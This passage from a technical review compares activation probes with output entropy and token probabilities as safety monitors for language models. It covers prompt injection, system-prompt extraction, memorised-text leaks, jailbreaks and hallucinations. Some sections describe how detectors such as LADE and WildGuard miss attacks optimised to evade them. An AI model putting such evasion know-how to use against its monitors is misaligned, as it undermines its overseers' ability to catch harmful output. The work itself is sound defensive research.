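A test set that mixes ordinary chats with harmless lookalikes can hide the problem. When harmless prompts come from several sources, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each source, weighted by that source's share of the harmless prompts. If 95% are ordinary chats with an AUROC of 0.941 and 5% are lookalikes with an AUROC of 0.348, the overall AUROC is 0.911. A developer would see only a small drop, even though the detector tends to rate legitimate questions about sensitive subjects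 as more dangerous than attacks.

### The direction depends on the threat

The sign of the entropy signal also varies from one threat to another. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that translates an activation into a short written explanation. Explaining every token is slow, so the paper tested whether a signal that is quick to compute could predict which positions would give an explanation that described the threat. It compared 13 signals, including entropy, on more than 4.7 million explanations from four models. The label records whether a position's explanation describes the threat, not whether the output is harmful.

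The direction of each signal had to be set separately for every dataset and model. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means the relevant positions have high entropy, and one below 0.5 means they have low entropy.

| Dataset | Threat | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | An instruction hidden in the data that the model reads | 0.372–0.452 |
| Tensor Trust | Human-written attempts to override the model's instructions | 0.510–0.611 |
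| Liars' Bench | Lies told by the model | 0.609–0.700 |
| Taboo models | A secret word that the model was fine-tuned to hint at but never say | 0.522–0.604 |

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each threat affects next-token prediction. A hidden instruction is fluent text that the model predicts easily, so entropy is low at those positions. When a model withholds a word, entropy is high where the word would go. Using the direction learned from one threat to detect the other would do worse than choosing positions at random.

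Even two collections of prompt injections, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, gave results in opposite directions. The Tensor Trust result is harder to interpret because its prompts tell the model to guard an access code. Explanations that mention this duty count as describing the threat even when nobody is attacking, and 68% to 86% of all positions had explanations that counted.

Entropy was also a weak signal. Neither entropy nor any other signal from the output distribution was the best of the 13 signals in any of the 14 combinations of dataset and model. Signals calculated from activations were best in 11 combinations, and signals from attention were best in the other three. A simple classifier that used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the chat template, beat the best single signal in 12 combinations.

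### Memorised text

When the risk is a leak of memorised text, the model is more confident in the risky output, which is the opposite of the pattern that Shen and colleagues found. The usual measure of confidence is loss, the average surprise of the tokens in a text, or perplexity, which is two raised to the loss in bits.

A ten-digit phone number has about 33 bits of surprise for a model that can only guess, or 3.3 bits per digit. If the model has memorised the number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.95, the total is 0.74 bits. Grammar doesn't make a phone number's digits predictable, so low surprise is good evidence that the number was in the training data. A number the model makes up will usually have high entropy, so no single entropy threshold can catch both leaks and falsehoods.

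Low loss is weak evidence of a leak when something else could explain it. "Please do not hesitate to contact me" has a low loss because the phrase is common, whether or not the model has memorised any particular letter. A popular software licence also has a low loss, and the model has probably memorised it after seeing it many times in training, but the licence is public, so reproducing it reveals nothing private. If a developer ranks a model's outputs by loss, lowest first, such passages are likely to come before a private address that appeared once in the training data and that the model only partly recalls.

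Comparing the loss with that of a second model, trained on different documents, removes many of these false alarms. The stock phrase and the licence have a low loss under both models, while the phone number has a low loss only under the model that memorised it. The comparison fails when private text has spread so widely that both models have memorised it. It also doesn't distinguish a private number from a harmless rare string, such as the serial number in a product manual. A low loss means that the model has probably seen the text, so somebody still has to decide whether the text is sensitive.

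Loss works better than entropy for this purpose partly because it depends on which token occurs. Jailbreak filters use loss in the opposite direction, flagging prompts with unusually high perplexity, because some attacks add near-nonsense strings. Nikolenko and colleagues note that such filters can wrongly flag many harmless prompts.

### The probabilities of particular tokens

Two recent detectors use information in the output distribution that entropy discards. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LeakGauge, which is designed to detect attempts to extract confidential text from the model's context, such as the developer's instructions (the system prompt) or private documents retrieved to help with an answer. This text is in the conversation, not memorised in the weights.

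LeakGauge appends a fixed sentence to the conversation, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and calculates the probability the model assigns to each token in that sentence. The model doesn't have to generate anything. These probabilities differ between attacks and ordinary questions, and a neural network with 16 hidden units and fewer than 500 parameters converts the log-probabilities into a risk score.

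In the strictest test, the classifier's training data included neither the attacks nor the confidential texts used in the test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.944 to 0.999 across 11 models and both kinds of confidential text. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed sentence with the first 20 tokens of the confidential text. This version resembles a test for memorised text, since it measures how readily the model would reproduce that passage. Its AUROCs were lower, between 0.813 and 0.979.

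Detection depended heavily on which tokens the classifier used. A classifier that used the log-probabilities of the last 20 input tokens, with no added sentence, did very well on attacks like those in its training set but often failed on new ones. For system prompts on Llama-4-Scout, its AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.545, while LeakGauge's fell from 0.976 to 0.950. The classifier without the added sentence had probably learned how particular attacks end.

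For system-prompt leaks, the harmless examples were factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, which look very different from attacks. A harder test would include requests to translate or summarise the user's own text, since some of the attacks also ask for a translation. LeakGauge also detects attempts, so it can raise an alarm even when the model would have refused.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, use the distribution over the first token of the reply. "Dark knowledge" is their term for the probabilities of all the tokens other than the most likely one. Their detector, LADE, works as follows:

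1. Average each token's first-position probability over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and keep the 500 tokens with the largest difference.
2. Represent a new request by its probabilities for those 500 tokens, scaled to add up to 1.
3. Measure the average distance from this vector to its five nearest neighbours among known harmful requests.
4. Block the request if the distance is below a threshold, which Lee and colleagues set so that it covers 90% of the known harmful requests.

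They report accuracy at this threshold rather than AUROC. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy over ten datasets of harmful, jailbreak and harmless prompts was 0.969, compared with 0.947 for WildGuard-7B, a guard model. The 0.969 figure is probably a little optimistic, because 90% was also the best-scoring setting in a comparison on these benchmarks. With 10 tokens instead of 500, accuracy was 0.887.

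The detector might only be picking up signs that the model is about to refuse. Safety training improves its accuracy, which averaged 0.684 on the base version of Gemma-7B and 0.940 on the instruction-tuned version. However, the probabilities of explicit refusal words such as "Sorry" were not enough on their own to detect harmful requests, particularly for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. When Lee and colleagues reselected the 500 tokens using only the 19 of 253 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had not refused, the detector still caught 96.5% of the harmful requests in a separate test.

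The best evidence comes from the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, which seldom refuses. It complied with 438 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without the detector and 29 with it. The first-token probabilities therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model was going to answer both. The entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers does not include that comparison. The detector did much worse on prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. Gemma answered 42 of 50 without the detector and 41 with it.

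An attacker who knows how LADE works can also evade it. Lee and colleagues optimised 50 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a harmful answer while increasing the distance from known harmful requests, and LADE caught 24. It caught all 50 when they didn't optimise the attacks to evade it. WildGuard-7B caught 11 of the attacks optimised to evade WildGuard-7B.

Lee and colleagues also tested LADE on the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the collection on which the entropy trend reversed. The false-alarm rate ranged from 1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 28% on Mistral-7B, so token probabilities were reliable for distinguishing these harmless prompts from the harmful ones they resemble on some models but not on others.

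## Experiments that scored both signals on the same outputs

Most tests of entropy on harmful content don't include a linear probe, so they can't show which signal is better. A direct comparison requires scoring the same labeled outputs with both detectors. Such comparisons are hard to find for harmful or sensitive content. Most researchers who score both signals label whether an answer is correct, so their results are relevant to detecting false statements but much less to detecting threats, weapons or private data.

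*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) comes close to a test on harmful content. It studies models that learn unwanted content from training data that warns against it. In some cases the probe's confidence was 0.99 for a safe output and about 0.10 for an output with the unwanted content, the reverse of what a detector should give. The model began the unwanted outputs with a phrase such as "Here is an example", which moved the activations away from the region the probe associated with that content. Entropy stayed low except at formatting boundaries, such as the start of a code block, so it didn't reveal the unwanted content either. Both signals can therefore miss the same output, although individual cases don't show how often this happens.

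*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares the two signals on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run an outside program. The labels mark errors rather than harm. The comparison excludes cases where the model failed to make a call, because there are no call tokens over which to average entropy. Testing only outputs that both detectors can score is fair, but it can leave out a kind of failure that only one of them could catch.

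### Trivia answers from seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and checked whether each answer matched the reference. They trained probes on the activations just before the answer and at its first four tokens. They compared these probes with confidence, the length-adjusted probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training. Confidence is closely related to entropy, but it also depends on which tokens the model chose.

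| Model | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in the five largest models. The paper's text gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087 for the two largest, but the AUROCs in its table differ by 0.101 and 0.081. With 500 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 in the middle of the table could be noise. The two largest gaps are less likely to be noise, especially since each probe score is the best of five token positions, which favors the probe.

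The probes were also at a disadvantage because each was trained on about 400 questions and read a single position near the start of the answer, whereas confidence covered the whole answer. Six of the seven models were base models, most of them small by current standards.

Roy and colleagues conclude that a probe's advantage is timing, because it can flag a question before the model writes anything, and they argue that output-based methods can't. That is true of confidence in a complete answer. But the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token in the same pass as the activation at the last prompt token, so their entropy is available just as early.

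The evidence that probes work best before the answer begins is also weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.630 before the first token and 0.601 four tokens later (p = 0.038). The smallest p-value among the seven models was 0.012, for Pythia-1.4B. Roy and colleagues state that this result survives the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. But with seven tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so neither result survives.

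AUROC over whole responses is a poor measure of timing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms for responses that fall into endless repetition. On the Llama and Mistral models, the rule with the highest AUROC raises an alarm only when the response reaches its length limit, which is too late to cut the loop short. Entropy and the probes also had AUROCs above 0.95. A developer who chose among these detectors by AUROC could pick one that never warns in time.

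### Fabricated names, dates and citations

The probe clearly outperformed output entropy on longer answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompted models for detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each person, date, place or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The probe scored every token, and each item received the highest score among its tokens.

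Obeso and colleagues found that a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Their headline figure of 0.90 comes from a probe trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the model's layers. The adapters change the model's activations, so that figure isn't for a linear probe on a fixed model. The researchers also tested next-token entropy and report that linear probes far outperformed the uncertainty-based baselines on long answers.

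Entropy probably works less well as a detector on long answers because they involve more choices that don't affect correctness. If a prompt asks for some landmark court cases, many real case names could come next, so entropy can be high at the start of a correct name. In a short trivia answer, nearly every token affects whether the fact is right.

Length can't fully explain the disagreement with Roy and colleagues, because the detectors in Obeso and colleagues' study also beat the baselines on short trivia answers. Obeso and colleagues used larger models and far more training data, with labels marking which tokens contained errors. Their long prompts came from LongFact, which has 2,280 prompts, and an extension about ten times as large. Probes trained only on short answers did not reach the same performance on long ones, which suggests that the type of training data mattered.

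Claude's labels contain errors that may favour the probe. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, Claude found 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If Claude tends to mark obscure but real people as unsupported, a probe trained on its labels can learn to do the same, and these mistakes will be scored as correct because the test labels share them. Entropy isn't trained on labels, so it can't learn this bias.

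In 2024, Kossen and colleagues had already combined the two signals in semantic entropy probes, which Obeso and colleagues describe as small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from activations. Training them required no correctness labels because the target was semantic entropy itself. Once trained, they needed only one answer. Their detection performance was competitive with that of full semantic entropy, but lower. The probes made semantic entropy much faster to estimate but kept its main weakness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so the probe learns to score that answer as safe. Obeso and colleagues avoided this by training their probes to predict whether facts were supported.

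### Errors already in the conversation

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried to detect errors in text the model had read, whereas Roy and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues tried to detect errors in text it had written. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the assistant's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong answer might be too large by one, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. The model then had to continue from it.

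The experiment compared the probe with six output signals, including peak entropy, mean entropy and the mean entropy of the first 20 tokens. In the table, "detection" means distinguishing conversations with an inserted error from clean ones. "Failure prediction" means identifying which inserted errors led to a wrong final answer on a problem that the model otherwise solved.

| Model | Best output signal, detection | Probe, detection | Probe, failure prediction |
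|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.587 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.694 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe is far better than output entropy at detection, and its performance held up in two checks. When Goel and colleagues kept every version of a problem on the same side of the train-test split, the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every model.

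Part of this success may come from the text alone. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before the first layer, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. These vectors depend only on which tokens are present, so a classifier that looked up the numbers and units in the conversation might also do well. Detection was harder with entropy, because Goel and colleagues computed it over the model's reply, which could look normal even after the model had read an error.

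The entropy scores may also have a technical fault. Peak entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in both Llama models, for both detection and failure prediction. A detector that gives every example the same score gets exactly 0.500, while random scores would usually give an AUROC slightly above or below that.

The probe predicted failure at close to chance, but activations may still contain information about failure, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect inserted errors and did not train another to predict failure. The instruction-tuned models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so at most that share could count as failures caused by the error. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.53 for the probe. Which signal performs better can therefore depend on whether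 the label describes the text the model read or the answer it gave.

### What changes when both signals are fitted

In most of these comparisons, researchers trained the probe on labelled examples but used entropy without any training. This gives the probe an advantage because it learns which direction indicates risk and can learn anything else that differs between the two classes in that dataset. Researchers often choose the best layer and token position for the probe as well. Untrained entropy follows one fixed rule, usually that higher entropy means higher risk.

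Goel and colleagues' results show how much the sign of the entropy score can matter. When Qwen3-4B used extended reasoning, peak entropy detected inserted errors with an AUROC of 0.308. They describe values below 0.5 as non-predictive, but reversing the sign would give 0.692.

Logistic regression on a single entropy value can only rescale the score or reverse its direction. Rescaling doesn't change how outputs are ranked, so an AUROC of 0.65 stays at 0.65. The fit does provide a threshold and a probability that a moderator can interpret. To change the ranking beyond reversing it, a classifier needs several entropy features, such as the values at different positions.

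Using several entropy features can help because different pooling rules can rank the same sentences differently. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives two common untrained baselines, the mean and the maximum of the token entropies in a sentence. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains an invented date, with 3 bits of entropy at the date and 0.1 bits at every other token. Its mean is 0.245 bits, lower than the mean of a correct sentence with 0.5 bits at every token. The mean therefore ranks the incorrect sentence as safer, while the maximum ranks the two correctly. A fitted classifier could learn from labelled examples how much weight to give the mean and the maximum, just as a probe can learn which tokens matter.

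Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, scored both signals against the same labels. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 from the first version to the last. Mishra and colleagues labelled a family as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in any version. Half of the 140 labelled families were sensitive.

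One experiment compared a classifier trained on next-token entropy with a probe trained on activations from layer 18 of 28. Both were tested on 70 sensitive families and 65 stable ones, all left out of training. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Detector | AUROC | Brier score | Sensitive families missed at 10% false positives |
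|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 64.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 71.4% |
| Nine output and text features, including entropy | 0.705 | 0.229 | 85.7% |
| The nine features plus activations | 0.772 | 0.224 | 71.4% |

The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than entropy's, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Mishra and colleagues computed this interval by repeatedly resampling the families and scoring both detectors on each sample. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which detector ranks families better. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy caught 25 of the 70 sensitive families and the probe caught 20.

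The test would need about 1,400 families, ten times as many as it had, for the interval around a gap of 0.033 to exclude zero. This is because the width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. Many comparisons of probes with output signals are too small to detect a difference of this size.

The AUROC of 0.760 is also somewhat optimistic, because the probe used the best of 28 layers and averaged activations across all four versions of a problem. A deployed monitor would see only one version, and a probe given one version had an AUROC of 0.747. On Llama-3.1-8B, a related probe worked best on the input before any processing, which suggests that it was recognising words. Mishra and colleagues make no claim about monitoring that model.

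The probe looks much better against a weaker baseline. It beat a classifier that used the words of the prompt, which had an AUROC of 0.651, by 0.109, more than three times its lead over fitted entropy. Mishra and colleagues recommend fitted output uncertainty as the standard baseline for any new probe. But their label is itself a change in output probability, so entropy may do better on this task than on most.

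### Ten features of the visible text

A probe can also beat entropy by detecting visible features of the answer. Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten of these features, such as length, format and completeness.

The result depended on how the answers were labelled. With labels based on matching keywords, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856 when tested on arguments unlike those in the training set. Two language models then relabelled the answers and agreed in at least 99% of cases. Under their stricter labels, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a model with four billion parameters, the visible features then had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Under more lenient labels, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837.

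The visible features did so well because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions. Adding the activations to these features didn't improve the results. In predictions made before the model began its answer, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, also did better than every probe. Villuri and colleagues stress that the activations may still contain information about correctness, but an experiment with open-ended answers can't show this unless it accounts for the visible text.

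*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small gain with a different set of questions. Using activations to predict correctness improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-only baseline. On questions about obscure subjects, using activations reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. Both differences were smaller than the usual variation between test folds.

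*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between information that any model can get from a question and information that only the answering model has, such as whether it recalled a fact. It trains a probe on one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If this probe works as well as one trained on the answering model's own activations, the signal was probably in the question. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes could detect fabrications in other models' answers, so at least part of their signal is available to other models.

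### Near-perfect scores on written errors

The source of the wrong answers can also make detection too easy. Some datasets pair a correct answer with one deliberately written to be wrong. In HaluEval-QA, for example, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. The model under test often assigns a low probability to such answers, so a probe may learn to recognise unlikely text instead of false text. *Inside-Out* (2025) raises this risk but doesn't measure it.

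A near-perfect AUROC on such a dataset can therefore be due to answer length alone. If the correct answers are mostly bare names and the written errors are mostly full sentences, counting words will separate them almost perfectly. The probe could learn this difference in length, and the total surprise of the answer would also reflect it. Neither result would be strong evidence that the signal detects a model's own mistakes, which have the same length and style as its correct answers. A developer can check for this by scoring the dataset on answer length alone, or by testing the probe on errors the model made itself.

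*Inside-Out* describes a different problem with training a probe on answers the model generated itself. A model tends to be right on familiar subjects and wrong on unfamiliar ones, so the probe may learn to detect familiar questions rather than correct answers. It would then give similar scores to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The paper instead trains its probe mainly on questions that the model can answer correctly, with both right and wrong answers to each.

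### Where probes still did better

Villuri and colleagues also had models judge conclusions by answering only YES or NO, to remove cues from the visible answer. They compared a probe with the margin between the YES and NO logits. The probe did better at every model size they tested, but only slightly better in the larger models.

| Model | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
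| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

Entropy over the two answers would match the margin only in the smallest model, so the last two rows understate how much the probe would outperform entropy.

A badly placed output threshold explained much of what looked like hidden knowledge. Moving the threshold at which the smallest model's answer switched from NO to YES raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its activations. Villuri and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare probes with a corrected output threshold before claiming that a model contains information that its answers don't show.

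The probe still performed usefully better in two situations. On the ant's shorter paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with only 0.587 for the smallest model's margin. On the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B judged wrongly, a probe trained on other arguments gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time. According to Villuri and colleagues, *Inside-Out* found a relative gap of 40% on factual questions between the knowledge revealed by hidden states and that revealed by token probabilities.

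The output also fails when it reverses the model's judgement. Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels B and A. With one ordering of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. Moving the threshold can't fix this, but a classifier fitted to labelled examples could reverse the sign.

### Replacing correctness labels with harm labels

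Entropy is suited to predicting whether an answer is correct because a model is more often wrong when it is unsure, but uncertainty has no consistent link with harm. The good results for confidence on trivia questions and for fitted entropy on physics problems are therefore weak evidence about harmful content. Entropy would probably do worse at detecting harmful content, except where the harmless examples are refusals.

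The test with inserted errors is the closest parallel to using probes to detect harmful requests, because in both cases the probe looks for a property of text that the model has read. In that test, the probe beat the best output signal by about 0.3 or more, and a similar lead on harmful requests seems likely. However, such a lead might be only weak evidence that activations are valuable, since a classifier that reads only the text could also do well.

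The probes for fabricated facts give better evidence about one kind of risky output, invented details that can do harm, such as a false legal citation or medical detail. A linear probe detected these much more reliably than semantic entropy did. But the probe learned to detect unsupported facts, not dangerous ones. It would probably give a low score to accurate instructions for making a poison, because every substance they name is real.

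A direct test on harmful content would use answers to both harmful and harmless requests and analyse refusals separately. It would fit the probe, several entropy features and a text classifier to the same labels, then resample the same answers for all three to get intervals for the differences between them. Comparing the signals within a category such as fraud or self-harm would require many more than a hundred or so answers, because with that few the interval would be about as wide as the one for the physics problems.

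## Linear probes by risk category, layer and token position

A harm probe's average score can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, looked for these differences across the 45 categories of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. Their system, SafeSwitch, predicts whether a model is about to give a harmful answer and, if so, changes the output matrix so that the model refuses and explains why. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction had an F1 score above 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful cases caught, and unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold.

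Accuracy was lowest for environmental crimes, financial advice and religion promotion. Han and colleagues suggest that these topics may be rare in the models' training text, but they didn't test this. They also found that categories in which the model complied more often were generally harder to predict.

Each SafeSwitch probe is a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 64 units, but the hidden layer improves F1 only slightly. When Han and colleagues predicted harmful answers in a single step from the final activation of the prompt, a linear probe had an F1 of 84.2%, the network with 64 hidden units 85.4%, and the best larger network 86.2%. Most of the rise to above 90% came from splitting the prediction into two steps and waiting until the model had written three tokens of its answer.

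### Why compliance makes prediction harder

In the two-step version, SafeSwitch multiplies two probabilities, each estimated by its own probe:

P(harmful answer) = P(the request is harmful) × P(the model complies)

If the first value is 0.9 and the second is 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the system intervenes. If the second value is only 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the system does not intervene, because the model will probably refuse anyway.

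Han and colleagues attribute the link between compliance and difficulty to deceptive requests that hide their harmful purpose. But the formula would produce this link even if the first probe recognised harmful requests equally well in every category. Suppose it misses 20% of them in each category and the compliance probe is always right. Accuracy is then 100% in a category where the model always refuses, because "no harmful answer" is the correct prediction even for the requests the first probe misses. It falls to 90% where the model answers half the requests, and to 80% where it answers all of them.

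Chance may also have affected which categories came last. The SORRY-Bench compliance rates in the paper are all multiples of 1/900, so the test set probably had 900 harmful requests, or 20 per category. If the true accuracy were 90% in every category, about two of the 45 would score 75% or lower by chance. The trend across all 45 categories is therefore more reliable than the list of the three lowest-scoring ones.

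### Similar directions for different harms

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Their comparison of attention output with the residual stream, described earlier, showed accuracy falling sharply on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, accuracy was high throughout and tended not to vary by subcategory, which seems to contradict the SafeSwitch results.

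The test was too small to show moderate differences, though. Each probe had only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Shah and colleagues kept 10% of the data for testing. If they split it by prompt, each test set had about two prompts. If they split it by token, the test tokens came from prompts also used in training.

The 55 probes were also nearly identical. Shah and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors, to the probes' weight vectors. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. If the vectors were equally long and equally similar to one another, a 95% share would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between any two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

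The highest-scoring words also suggest that the probes weren't specific to their subcategories. Nine of the weapon probe's top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", were also in the data-theft probe's top ten. Both probes had probably learned mainly what distinguishes harmful questions from Alpaca instructions.

Maruyama and Pace found more structure using 1,000 prompts per category. In an unreviewed post on the online forum LessWrong, they studied 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model Olmo 3 7B. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven harm categories and compared the directions.

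The directions for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were close together at every stage of training. Privacy was the clearest outlier, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Some of this separation remained in the final model. But a similar pattern existed before training, when the model couldn't have learned what privacy is, so some of the separation must reflect the wording of the prompts.

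Part of the similarity between categories comes from the method, because both studies compare every harm category with harmless prompts from a common source. If the average activations for two harmful categories and the harmless set were three vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the two harm directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract the same harmless average. This effect is too small to explain the near-identical probes of Shah and colleagues, but it makes a moderate similarity weak evidence that two harms have anything in common.

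### Large differences within one category

A probe's score for a category can depend heavily on the dataset. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes on social media posts from two collections. X-Sensitive provided 200 posts about self-harm and 200 with no sensitive content. SH-Detection provided 600, half of them about self-harm. The models only read the posts, so the experiment tests how well a probe recognises self-harm in a user's text.

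| Model | AUROC on X-Sensitive | AUROC on SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.972 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.969 |

Both columns use the same category, models and training method, but the scores differ by 0.14 to 0.22. On X-Sensitive, most of the missed posts used figurative language, mentioned self-harm in a legal or news context, or referred to popular culture. Most of the false alarms were mental health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, or descriptions of somebody else's crisis. These false alarms used self-harm vocabulary but didn't express the writer's own distress.

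Scores for detecting harm in general vary similarly across datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network on the final activation of the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. The same design had an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

Scores also differ between the targets that studies group together as risky content. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a detector that scores every token separately for the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination (invented content). SingProbe passes activations from three layers through an attention block before a linear classifier scores them, so it isn't a plain linear probe.

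On Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group's own model, the average F1 was 0.867 for harmful requests and 0.873 for unsafe responses. In one experiment, AUROC with three layers was about 0.96 for requests, 0.968 for responses and 0.796 for hallucination. The hallucination score ranged from 0.600 on the FAVA dataset to 0.967 on WikiBio. When the model wrote its own answers instead of reading supplied ones, the average was 0.727, though on a different collection of questions.

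This gap between harm and falsehood is much larger than the gap between harmful requests and harmful responses. A false date looks like a true one, whereas threats and weapon instructions usually have recognisable content. The three outputs share the same layers and attention block, so a difference in probe design can't explain the gap.

### One mechanism for harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* presents evidence that seems to point the other way. In that paper, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a model uses some of the same parameters to produce very different kinds of harmful answer. Their method has four steps:

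1. Collect harmful answers from a jailbroken version of the model.
2. Estimate how much less likely those answers would become if a given weight were zero, and repeat this for every weight.
3. Exclude the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks.
4. Set the highest-ranked remaining weights to zero.

Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 out of eight billion, led it to give far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. Its scores on general benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop in following instructions.

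Orgad and colleagues checked whether different harms share these weights by selecting them using one category and testing the model on another, leaving out prompts that belonged to both. Removing the weights selected using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for two harmful categories overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

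Writing harmful content and recognising it depend on largely different weights. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for writing harmful answers, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain why a request was harmful. A probe that reads the user's request relies on recognition, so it may detect some kinds of request better than others even if the model uses a shared mechanism to write harmful answers.

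Orgad and colleagues show that the shared weights are necessary to produce an answer, but they aren't sufficient, since a model left with only these weights doesn't work at all. Writing malware also requires knowledge of programming, and writing a fraudulent letter requires knowledge of banks. The activations can therefore contain a component common to all harms as well as components specific to each one.

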